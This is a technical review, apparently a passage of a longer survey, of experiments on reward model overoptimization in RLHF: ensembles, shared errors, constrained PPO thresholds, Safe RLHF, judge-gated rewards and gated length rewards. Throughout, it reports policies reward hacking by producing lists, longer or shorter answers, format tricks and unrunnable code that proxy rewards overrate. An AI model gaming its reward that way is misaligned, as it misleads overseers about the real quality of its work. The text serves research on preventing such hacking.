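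These results are less favorable to conservative rules than those of Coste and colleagues. Noise probably explains part of the difference. Conservative rules help most when individual members make large errors, as small models trained on flipped labels do. With more accurate members, taking the minimum discards four useful scores out of five. The amount of search also differed. Picking the best of 12,500 responses moves much further from the starting model than picking the best of 64 (a KL divergence of about 8.4 against 3.2).

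### Why shared errors defeat every rule

Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what policies wrote after training against ensembles with varied pretraining. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of preferred and rejected responses alike were lists, but after training, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual ensemble members changed in the same ways, because all the members scored these habits highly.

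To see why no rule helps, write member $i$'s score as

$$r_i = q + c + u_i,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $c$ is an error that all members share and $u_i$ is the member's own error. Adding $c$ to every score raises the mean, the median and the minimum by exactly $c$. It leaves the variance unchanged, so a variance penalty has nothing to act on.

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that even a more complex rule can't detect a shared error from the scores alone. If $q$ rises by some amount and every member's error falls by the same amount, the scores don't change. For example, a response of quality 6 that every member scores accurately gets the same scores as a response of quality 1 that every member overrates by 5, so any rule that uses only the scores must reward them equally.

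In practice, members share some of their errors and not others. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the mean of $J$ members is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, five members are worth 1.67 independent members, and no number of members is worth more than two.

Afrin and Shihab also bound how far the winning response's average score can overstate its quality. For errors without heavy tails, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\log K / J_{\text{eff}}}$ when the policy proposes $K$ candidates. At $\rho = 0.5$, going from one member to five lowers the bound by 23%, while increasing the candidates from 64 to 12,500 raises it by 51%. More search can therefore outweigh an ensemble's protection.

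Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that an ensemble's members give usefully different scores near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but that far from this data they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Varying the pretraining also can't remove an error that the members learn from the preference data. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the responses raters choose are disproportionately long, so reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found that all of them significantly favored responses that agreed with the user, although the four newer ones did so much less than the oldest.

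### Several outputs on one network

Running five full reward models during training takes a lot of memory. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, attached three linear outputs, called heads, to one network. All three heads estimated the same quality, and the lowest of their scores was used as the reward. The policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. Under PPO, a single reward model led to overoptimization. The shared network reached about the same gold score as three separate models, with one pass through the reward data instead of three.

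Shared features should make shared errors more likely. Each output is a weighted sum of the same features, so if the network represents a confident mistake and a correct answer identically, every output must give them the same score. Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining runs supports this. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, the three separate models also came from one pretrained network, so the similar gold scores don't contradict it. The test suggests that sharing the fine-tuned features as well does little harm, but it didn't include an ensemble with varied pretraining for comparison.

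Other evidence on shared networks is mixed. Ahmed and colleagues cite Gleave and Irving's earlier finding that, in summarisation, disagreement among outputs on a shared network was only weakly related to actual error. Ahmed and colleagues think the difference in tasks may explain why their own results were better. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which an intermediate design resisted reward hacking better than linear outputs did. That design gives each member a small set of trainable adjustments inside the network (LoRA), so the members' features can differ.

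*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) adds ten outputs to a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. It reports that disagreement among the outputs reflects meaningful differences in learned preferences. This supports treating disagreement as a warning, but it doesn't show that a reward is safe to trust when the outputs agree.

### Different data and new labels

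Ensemble members can also differ in their training data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to policies instead of reward models. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the policy's probabilities imply a reward. Barla and colleagues split the comparisons into separate parts, train one policy on each, and favor responses that every policy gives a reasonable probability.

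Ordinary DPO improved and then declined over repeated passes through the data, while the combined policy improved and then levelled off. At its best, the combined policy beat its starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral. The better of two other methods designed to reduce overoptimization reached 70.7% and 82.8%.

For finite sets of prompts and responses, they prove that the combined policy competes with any policy whose responses the data covers well, even if the data covers other responses poorly. The proof needs far more ensemble members than the two or three that worked in practice. It requires 27 for one prompt with ten possible responses at 95% confidence. Adding members hurt performance in two of the models because each member had less data. Coste and colleagues had avoided splitting their data for the same reason.

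New labels can correct an error that all the existing models share. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with the same gold model as Coste and colleagues. In each round, the gold model compared the current policy's responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model was trained on the results. Training that model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds gave the highest gold scores.

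With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the models from all rounds did no better than using only the latest. With 160-million-parameter models, both the mean and the minimum came close to pooling the data. The ensembles of smaller models may have done worse because their oldest members were not trained on the kinds of responses that later policies produce. The mean still gives those members' scores equal weight, and the minimum lets a single one of them set the combined score. Even with pooled data, the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimization remained.

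### Penalising unfamiliar responses

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. The method doesn't use an ensemble. An unusual response produces a large error, so it can lose reward even if every reward model would overrate it.

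They selected the best of up to 512 responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used answer correctness as the true reward. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
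| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from heavy search. But on the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked even better, so much of the benefit came from avoiding a bad evaluator. Some of it may come from formatting, because in Yu and colleagues' published example the penalty rejected a wrong answer that wasn't in the required format. A penalty on unfamiliarity can't catch a shared error in a typical-looking response, and it also discourages good but unusual answers.

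### What a gold model can't show about human judgment

Because the gold model defines which labels are right, an ensemble that copied its bias toward long answers would count as accurate. Flipping some labels at random doesn't imitate human error well, because people make patterned mistakes that every ensemble member can learn. Random flips make a reward model less certain without favoring any particular kind of response. Coste and colleagues' noisy labels therefore match the amount of human disagreement better than its pattern, and they produce the kind of error that ensembles handle best.

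With human preference data, the evaluator may be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their larger T5 evaluator on the same comparisons as the reward models it evaluated. When they instead used a PaLM 2 model not trained on those comparisons, more of the reinforcement learning runs showed signs of reward hacking. If the evaluator shares an error with the ensemble, subtracting one score from the other cancels the error and hides it.

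Mistakes that only the evaluator makes have the opposite effect. Afrin and Shihab show that these mistakes look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. They recommend measuring against two evaluators with independent errors, such as an exact check and a separate judge model. Two closely related language models would be less convincing as evaluators.

### What carries over to heads for different qualities

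In these experiments, the mean and the minimum of the ensemble's scores often performed similarly because the members mostly agreed. A sum and a minimum may perform differently when each model scores a different quality, since accurate scores can then be far apart.

The variance penalty carries over worst because it treats a real difference between two qualities as a sign of error. With two heads and $\lambda = 0.5$, once correctness scores more than two points above tone, improving correctness further lowers the reward, so the policy can gain reward by making its answers less correct.

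Developers can still use an ensemble for each quality, combining the correctness models into one score and the tone models into another before applying a sum, gate or constraint. This protects each score against errors that only one model makes. It doesn't help when a head is valid but easy to satisfy, because five accurate length checks would always give the same result.

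## Constrained RLHF experiments on overoptimization

An ensemble protects against errors that its members don't share, whereas a constraint protects against a head that is reliable only up to a certain score. If developers can find that score, called the head's proxy point, they can train the policy to reach it without exceeding it. Moskovitz and colleagues tried this in what was, to their knowledge, the first study of overoptimization with a combined reward.

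### A dialogue task with two heads

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. About 35,000 training examples came from DailyDialog, a collection of human conversations. Both rewards compared the policy's line with the human speaker's. The first was METEOR, which scores overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second used a classifier that sorts lines by intent, such as asking a question or giving information, and was 1 if the two lines had the same intent and 0 if not.

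Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other measures of the text as the true reward, rather than human ratings. Three of these (BLEU, SacreBLEU and ROUGE-2) use other formulas to measure overlap with the human line. The other three count as measures of diversity, though one is based on the length of the longest output. The researchers chose measures that would rise and then fall as training raised either head, and did not intend the average to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether constraints help where overoptimization occurs, not how often combined rewards lead to it.

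### Finding proxy points separately and jointly

Each head's proxy point was found by training policies on that head alone, without a KL penalty, in five runs per head. The true reward rose and then fell, and the proxy point was the head's score when the true reward peaked.

But training on one head also changes the other's score, which shifts the peak in true reward. Suppose two heads have scores $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0, and the true reward is $-(a-1)^2 - (b-1)^2$, which is highest at (1, 1). If training on the first head alone also raises the second by half as much, the true reward peaks at $a = 1.2$, because until then the gain from raising $b$ outweighs the loss from pushing $a$ past 1. If training on the first head instead lowers the second by half as much, the peak comes at $a = 0.4$. Both values would be misleading thresholds for a policy trained on the two heads together.

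Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also looked for a joint proxy point. They pooled the measurements from the single-head runs, fitted a surface that predicts the true reward from both scores, and took the surface's highest point, ignoring regions with little data. This joint point differed from the pair of separate proxy points, and it is a prediction from the fitted surface, not a measurement of a policy from any of the runs. Their constrained methods used thresholds of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

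### Five training objectives

They compared five ways of using the two heads:

| Method | What training maximises | Condition on each head's average score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | weighted sum of the heads | none |
| PPO-SAT | closeness of the heads to their proxy points | none |
| μ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | at or above the proxy point |
| All-PPO | weighted sum of the heads | at or below the proxy point |
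| ξ-PPO | closeness to the starting model | equal to the proxy point |

In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the main reward is the negative KL divergence, following Gao and colleagues, who compare divergence to a resource that the policy spends. These two methods keep the divergence as low as they can while still reaching the thresholds. The other three methods use an ordinary KL penalty whose strength rises when the divergence exceeds 0.5.

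A weighted sum of the reward models with a KL penalty would have the same optimum as ξ-PPO if its fixed weights were chosen correctly. ξ-PPO in effect searches for those weights, which can be negative.

PPO-SAT penalises the squared distance between each head's score and its target. This suits a head like METEOR better than one that scores only 0 or 1. With an intent target of 0.48, a response with the wrong intent scores 0 and misses by 0.48, while one with the right intent scores 1 and misses by 0.52. If the penalty applies to each response separately, it favors the wrong intent. Moskovitz and colleagues object instead that someone still has to choose the weights.

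### Which methods worked best

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest true reward, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end of training. Each result averages five runs of 128,000 steps. To keep the comparison fair, Moskovitz and colleagues gave PPO and PPO-SAT the best fixed weights from ten initial runs, the same number of runs that they had used to find the proxy points.

All three constrained methods roughly satisfied their constraints. ξ-PPO ended close to both thresholds, All-PPO stayed below them, and μ-PPO met or exceeded the required level on both heads. But μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past the proxy point, which may explain why it performed slightly worse than ξ-PPO.

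All-PPO did worse than the other two constrained methods even though it kept its scores within their ceilings. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this to instability, which arises because the objective rewards the same scores that the constraints limit. In one run they show, the multipliers and both scores swung widely throughout training. They note that this instability is worst when a threshold lies in the middle of a head's range, and that averaging over several runs can hide it.

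They also trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs per method and settings tuned for the original length. ξ-PPO remained more stable. This makes sense because a fixed weighting gives the policy the same incentive to raise a head's score after its proxy point as before it. Weights that work well at 128,000 steps may do so only because training stops before the policy overoptimizes.

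### Why a floor lets a head overshoot

The difference between μ-PPO and ξ-PPO comes from the range of weights that each allows. Both combine the advantages from the KL reward and the two heads as

$$A = (2 - w_1 - w_2)\,A_{\text{KL}} + w_1 A_1 + w_2 A_2,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from the Lagrange multipliers. For a floor, a sigmoid function keeps each weight between 0 and 1. For an equality target, the hyperbolic tangent allows weights from −1 to 1.

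Suppose intent has just reached its threshold of 0.48 while METEOR is still at 0.21, and each gain of 0.01 in METEOR raises intent by 0.02. Under the floors, intent's weight falls toward zero, but METEOR's stays high until METEOR reaches 0.23, by which time intent has risen to 0.52. The constraints don't penalize this rise, so the only downward pull comes from the KL reward, which applies to the whole policy. Under an equality target, intent's weight turns negative once its score passes 0.48, so training favors ways of improving METEOR that don't also raise intent.

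The sigmoid adds to the problem because it never reaches zero, so a head that has met its floor keeps a small positive weight. That weight shrinks only as fast as the multiplier can adjust. Moskovitz and colleagues found that if the multipliers' optimizer used much momentum, which carries past changes forward, the multipliers stayed high for too long after the policy met a constraint. They therefore kept momentum low.

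Floors are still the right choice for a head without a proxy point, such as an accurate correctness check. But a floor does little when a head is easy to satisfy, because the policy meets the floor at once. Li and colleagues found that a Lagrangian rule can fail in this situation.

### Sensitivity to the thresholds

Constraints help only if the thresholds are about right. Moskovitz and colleagues reran ξ-PPO with both thresholds 10% lower, and again with both 10% higher, which put the intent threshold at roughly 0.43 and 0.53. With the lower thresholds, the true reward rose faster at first because the policy met the targets early and could then move back toward the starting model. The reward then levelled off lower than it had with the original thresholds.

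With the higher thresholds, training ignored the KL reward and pushed both heads past the point where they were useful. The formula for $A$ shows why. If the policy can't reach either threshold, both weights climb toward 1 and the weight on the KL reward, $2 - w_1 - w_2$, falls to zero. The method then becomes the unpenalised sum of the two heads that it was supposed to prevent. Setting a threshold too high is therefore probably more dangerous than setting it too low.

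The joint proxy point also worked better than the two separate ones, as the earlier example would suggest.

### Searching for thresholds during training

Finding proxy points through separate runs is expensive. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within a single run, using the Nelder–Mead method, which looks for a maximum without needing gradients. With two heads, it works on a triangle whose corners are pairs of thresholds:

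1. Train the policy with ξ-PPO until it reaches the thresholds at each corner, and measure the true reward there.
2. Take the corner with the lowest true reward and reflect it through the midpoint of the other two. If the worst corner is (0.40, 0.18) and the others are (0.44, 0.20) and (0.42, 0.21), the new corner is (0.46, 0.23).
3. If the new corner does very well, try going further in the same direction. If it does badly, try a point closer in, and if that fails too, shrink the whole triangle toward the best corner.
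4. Repeat.

Some pairs of thresholds are unreachable, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. To avoid wasting the run on them, the search starts near the untrained policy's scores and uses at most an eighth of the training steps on any one pair.

The search matched the strong results of the other constrained methods fairly well and used 256,000 steps in total, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs plus a final one. One run settled on a local maximum, but others found the best pair of thresholds. Moskovitz and colleagues caution that only a small range of threshold pairs was feasible, so the first triangle had a fair chance of already containing a reasonable one.

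### The need for a true reward

Every version of the method needs some access to the true reward. In this experiment a program computed it, but if people were the judges, developers would have to pause training from time to time to collect ratings. Fixed weights also require a measure of true quality, both to choose the weights and to decide when to stop training.

Fitting the surface would take much more data with more heads. A full polynomial of degree ten, the kind used to find the joint proxy point, has 66 coefficients with two heads and 3,003 with five. A simpler surface would need less data but might miss the peak. Nelder–Mead scales better because it needs only one more corner for each added head, though each move still requires more training and another evaluation.

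The experiments used the same average of six measures to set the thresholds, choose the fixed weights and rank the final policies, so the results are also somewhat circular. They show that constraints can be a good way to use a true reward when one is available, but not that people would like the resulting policies.

### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

Learned reward models, which most developers use, fail less predictably than METEOR, a fixed formula, or the intent head, a small classifier. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO with a reward model trained on preferences. The policy was Alpaca-7B. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on them.

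They located the proxy point much as Moskovitz and colleagues had. They trained several policies with PPO and no KL penalty, noted the proxy score at which the gold score began to fall, and kept the most conservative value. They also replaced the hyperbolic tangent with a cut-off at −1 and 1, because their runs had few steps and the multiplier was adjusting too slowly.

The constraint kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Response lengths varied more unpredictably during training than under any other method in the comparison. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

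A proxy point depends on both the reward head and how the policy reached that point. An average score of 2 can come from responses that deserve a 2, or from responses that deserve a 1 but that the model overrates by a point. Dai, Chen and colleagues found evidence that overrated responses become more common during training. They sorted responses by whether they contained any token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. Across three PPO runs, the proxy model agreed with the gold model's preferences 72% to 76% of the time on responses without such tokens, but only 58% to 62% of the time on responses with them. The share of responses with such tokens grew during training.

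In theory, ξ-PPO with only one head seeks the same policy that an ordinary KL penalty of the right strength would produce, so its gold score should be as steady as its proxy score. A drifting gold score suggests that training never settled on this policy and instead moved among others with similar proxy scores. The failure would then come from optimization as much as from the threshold. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, also describe constrained methods as often unstable because they are sensitive to their settings.

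This evidence has limits. Dai, Chen and colleagues tested constrained PPO as a baseline for their own method, which assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that are unlikely under the reward model's training data. Their method had the highest gold scores, but better tuning might have helped the baseline. The test also used a single reward model, so it can't show how well constraints balance several rewards. It still weakens the case for setting a threshold once and keeping it for the rest of training.

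### Safe RLHF

A threshold is easier to set if the head's scale has a meaningful zero. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) built a harm head with such a zero. Annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the questions made annotators more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

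The helpfulness head is an ordinary reward model. The harm head, or *cost model*, learns from both the comparisons and the labels. If $y_1$ is the more harmful response in a pair and $C$ is the cost, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a response with an unsafe label and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual one and fixes only differences. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which removes the arbitrary zero point that makes most learned scores hard to constrain.

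Dai, Pan and colleagues wanted to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost instead, with an adjustable safety margin. *BeaverTails* (2023) had described a similar use of the technique on the same starting model. As with any limit on an average, very safe answers can offset harmful ones.

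The researchers applied the procedure to Alpaca-7B three times. Each round used new responses, new annotations and new versions of both heads, and from the second round the researchers also searched for prompts that made the model misbehave. Human annotators judged 53.1% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on pairwise wins, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which corresponds to beating the original model about 89% and 80% of the time.

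Dai, Pan and colleagues also compared their adaptive multiplier with a weighted sum, which is more relevant to the choice of rule. They trained policies on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using multiples of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Very low and very high multiples improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the improvements, as judged by GPT-4, were still smaller than with the adaptive multiplier.

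In principle, a fixed weight between those tested could have matched the adaptive one. But the best weight probably changes during training, since a policy that often gives harmful answers needs more pressure to avoid them than one that rarely does. By the third round, the model already met the limit, and training mostly went into making it more helpful.

These results provide less evidence about overoptimization. The cost limit restrains harm, but nothing caps the helpfulness score, and when the multiplier is low, the policy can exploit any flaw in the helpfulness head. Human ratings of helpfulness kept rising, so there was no sign of serious exploitation, but the fresh data and retrained heads in each round may explain this as much as the constraint does. The cost model also made errors, classifying about 96% of test responses correctly in the first round but only about 85% in the next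 two, when the prompts were harder.

Later work has mostly tightened the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee the final model meets its cost limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Its own method balances reward against cost during text generation, without changing the model's weights. All of these methods depend on an accurate cost model.

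### A mixture of judges

The largest of these experiments replaced limits on averages with conditions on each response. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 on five kinds of task at once: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and coding, keeping users engaged, and handling harmful requests. Each kind had its own set of *judges*, which pass or fail a response, and a reward model, which similar tasks sometimes shared. Some judges were programs that compared a mathematical answer with the correct one, ran unit tests on code, or checked instructions such as "answer in two paragraphs". Others were language models that checked for false claims, unsafe content or needless refusals.

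Formally, the method maximises the reward on condition that every response satisfies every judge. In practice there are no Lagrange multipliers. In the main version, a response $y$ earns

$$R = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big) & \text{if it passes every judge,} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails any,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar y$ is a baseline response to the same prompt. This is a strict form of gate. A passing response always earns something, so it beats any failing one, and no response can earn more than 1 however far the policy inflates the reward model's score. A response two points better than the baseline already earns 0.88. A further factor reduces the reward as the response becomes more probable than it was under the starting model, down to zero at a set limit.

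Separating the tasks avoids applying the same weights to all of them. Xu and colleagues note that weighting helpfulness at 90% and harmlessness at 10% may suit ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. They also let the policy move further from the starting model on tasks with precise judges, like mathematics, than on general chat, where the judges were less reliable.

The table shows results after 600 updates. MBPP and HumanEval consist of short programming problems, and "examples" are solved problems included in the prompt.

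| Measure | Starting model | PPO | With judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, no examples | 51% | 0.2% | 63% |
| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% | 62% |
| HumanEval, no examples | 15% | 0.6% | 76% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% |
| MATH | 44% | 46% | 48% |
| Unsafe responses to adversarial prompts | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 16% | 12% | 4% |

PPO's coding scores without examples fell almost to zero, which Xu and colleagues call severe reward hacking. With four examples, the policy did about as well as before, so it could still program. It had probably drifted into a style of answer that the reward model scored highly but the tests couldn't run. The starting model scored 15% on HumanEval without examples and 70% with them, which also suggests that the form of the answer matters a great deal.

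PPO used a single reward model trained on all the data, so the judges were not its only difference from the new method. In a second test, Xu and colleagues removed only the judges from the new method. Zero-shot coding scores began to fall after about 180 updates, much as they had under PPO. Mathematics scores still improved, but by less.

The judges clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear whether this was due to the gate or to the new information the judges provided. Unit tests measure almost exactly what a coding benchmark measures, so a sum that gave them enough weight might have worked as well. Results were more mixed with the less exact judges. Needless refusals fell from 16% to 4%, but unsafe responses rose from 3% to 5% despite a safety judge. Another version, based on direct preference optimization, cut unsafe responses to 1%, but the resulting model refused 24% of harmless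 requests.

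## Experiments that reweight, normalise or gate an easy reward

Several recent experiments use tasks where a program can check the final answer, so developers can see directly whether a policy is collecting an easy reward while failing at the main task. Most train a model on mathematics problems with one reward for the correct answer and an easier one for length or format. They try to keep the easy reward from dominating training by standardising the rewards separately, adjusting their weights or gating the easy one.

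### Separate normalisation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the smallest possible group, in which a policy answers a question twice and each answer can earn two pass-or-fail rewards. If the totals are 0 and 1, their mean is 0.5 and their sample standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean and standard deviation both double, so the answer that earns both rewards gets the same advantage as the answer that earned one in the first case.

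GDPO standardises each reward within the group and adds the results, as MO-GRPO does. In a group of two answers scored on two rewards, an answer that wins on one reward and ties on the other gets 0.71, and an answer that wins on both gets 1.41. GDPO then rescales the sums across the batch of prompts so that advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

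Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases, with advantages of 0.5 and 1. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format, produced no outputs in the right format, compared with 76.3% under GRPO and 80.7% under GDPO. GDPO also had the highest accuracy, at 32.8% against 30.2% for GRPO. The percentages are averages over five runs.

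Normalising each reward separately can still leave a long correct answer tied with a short wrong one. In a group of two such answers, the correct one gets 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for length, and the wrong one gets the reverse, so both totals are zero. The same happens in any group where every answer earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, because each answer's two standardised scores are then exact opposites. Liu and colleagues give a three-answer group of this kind as a case that GDPO can distinguish, but under their formula each answer's advantages add up to zero.

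### A smaller weight or a gate

The more informative test of easy rewards used DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model that writes long answers. Liu and colleagues trained it on competition-level mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. In a companion run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

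They next lowered the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share. This makes some sense, because at any positive weight a short answer still scores higher than a long one that is equally correct. The policy therefore still has an incentive to shorten answers, and the weight matters only when shortening them reduces accuracy.

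The alternative was a gate that gives the length reward only to correct answers. A short wrong answer now gets no reward, whereas before it received as much as a long correct one.

| AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, equal sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, equal sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length | 53.3% | 29.2% |
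| GDPO, gated length | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both sums left the model less accurate than it was before training. The gate raised accuracy under either algorithm, but only the gate combined with GDPO beat the starting model. Long answers also became more common, a tradeoff that designers who put correctness first would probably accept. With the gate in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, as expected.

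The accuracy gain is less certain than it appears in the table. AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points equals about one and a half problems, although the model answered each one 16 times. On four other mathematics benchmarks, the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and 1.9 points. Under GRPO, the gate lowered accuracy on three of the four and did not raise it on the fourth.

### Side effects of a gated length reward

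Li and colleagues proved that a gate leads the policy to make real attempts at the problem, but in their model the policy cannot learn to shorten its solutions. When a policy can learn this, a gate may still put too much pressure on it to be brief.

With Liu and colleagues' gate, a wrong answer earns 0, a long correct one 1 and a short correct one 2. Let $p$ be the share of answers in a group that are correct, and $q$ the share of those that are short. The group's mean reward is $p(1+q)$, so a long correct answer falls below the mean whenever

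$$p > \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

The threshold is the same under GDPO. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, proves a general version of this result for GRPO-style advantages. Its gate counted a correct answer as short if its length was at or below the median for correct answers in the group. When half of the correct answers count as short, training lowers the probability of every long correct answer once more than two-thirds of the group is correct, which means at least 11 answers in a group of 16. The median also falls as answers get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them never ends.

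Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, found a more serious failure. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, giving only correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 that was larger for shorter answers. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark, using 5,553 tokens on average. In one run, accuracy after 1,200 steps was 84.4% at 2,255 tokens. In a second run that differed only in its random seed, accuracy fell to 59.6% at 591 tokens.

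The policy in the second run gave worse answers without earning more reward. With 59.6% of its answers correct, it could earn at most 0.77 per answer from correctness and brevity together, while the first run earned 0.84 from correctness alone. The gated reward ranked the two policies correctly, but training still moved to the worse one. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's standardisation. When every answer in a group is correct, only length distinguishes them, and dividing by a small standard deviation turns differences of a few tokens into large advantages. Two runs can't establish this explanation, but they show that gating alone isn't always enough.

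Their remedy keeps the gate but compares length with a moving average from the policy's recent correct answers, and reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. This cut token use on MATH-500 by 62%, with accuracy close to that of the starting model.

### Raising the weight of the lowest score

Another approach changes the weights during training. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, argue that the weakest score limits a model's overall performance, and propose two rules for updating the weights at regular intervals. The "inverse" rule makes a head's weight proportional to

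$$\frac{1}{\bar r_i + 1 + \sqrt{2 \ln t / n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the head's average standardised score so far, $t$ is the number of steps and $n_i$ counts how often the algorithm has sampled that head. A low average therefore means a high weight. The "delta" rule instead gives more weight to heads whose averages have recently risen. Easy rewards usually rise first, so this rule may initially favor them, but they lose the extra weight once they level off.

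The gains over equal weights varied. On one set of questions requiring cited answers, Llama-3-8B averaged 48.7 across fluency, correctness and citation quality with equal weights, 49.2 with the inverse rule and 47.7 with the delta rule. The inverse rule helped more on eight online-shopping skills, where the same model averaged 48.3 before training, 45.9 after training with equal weights and 51.6 with the inverse rule. However, a model of about a billion parameters scored slightly lower on the shopping tasks after training with the inverse rule than before training. Chen and colleagues looked for reward hacking only by reading example answers, and they reported only the metrics they trained on.

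### Three signals instead of one

Yuan and colleagues developed their adaptive weights in response to the mathematics run in which accuracy fell while the summed reward rose. Most answers in that run became short, well formatted and wrong, so few groups had a correct answer to reinforce.

Yuan and colleagues give head $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\;\Big(1 + \lambda \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\;\text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i),$$

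where $\mu_i$ is the running average of the head's score, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of those averages over all heads, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation and $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in $\mu_i$. The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth version of "z if positive, otherwise zero". The three factors favor heads that lag behind the others, vary a lot or have stopped improving. The method then rescales the weights to average one.

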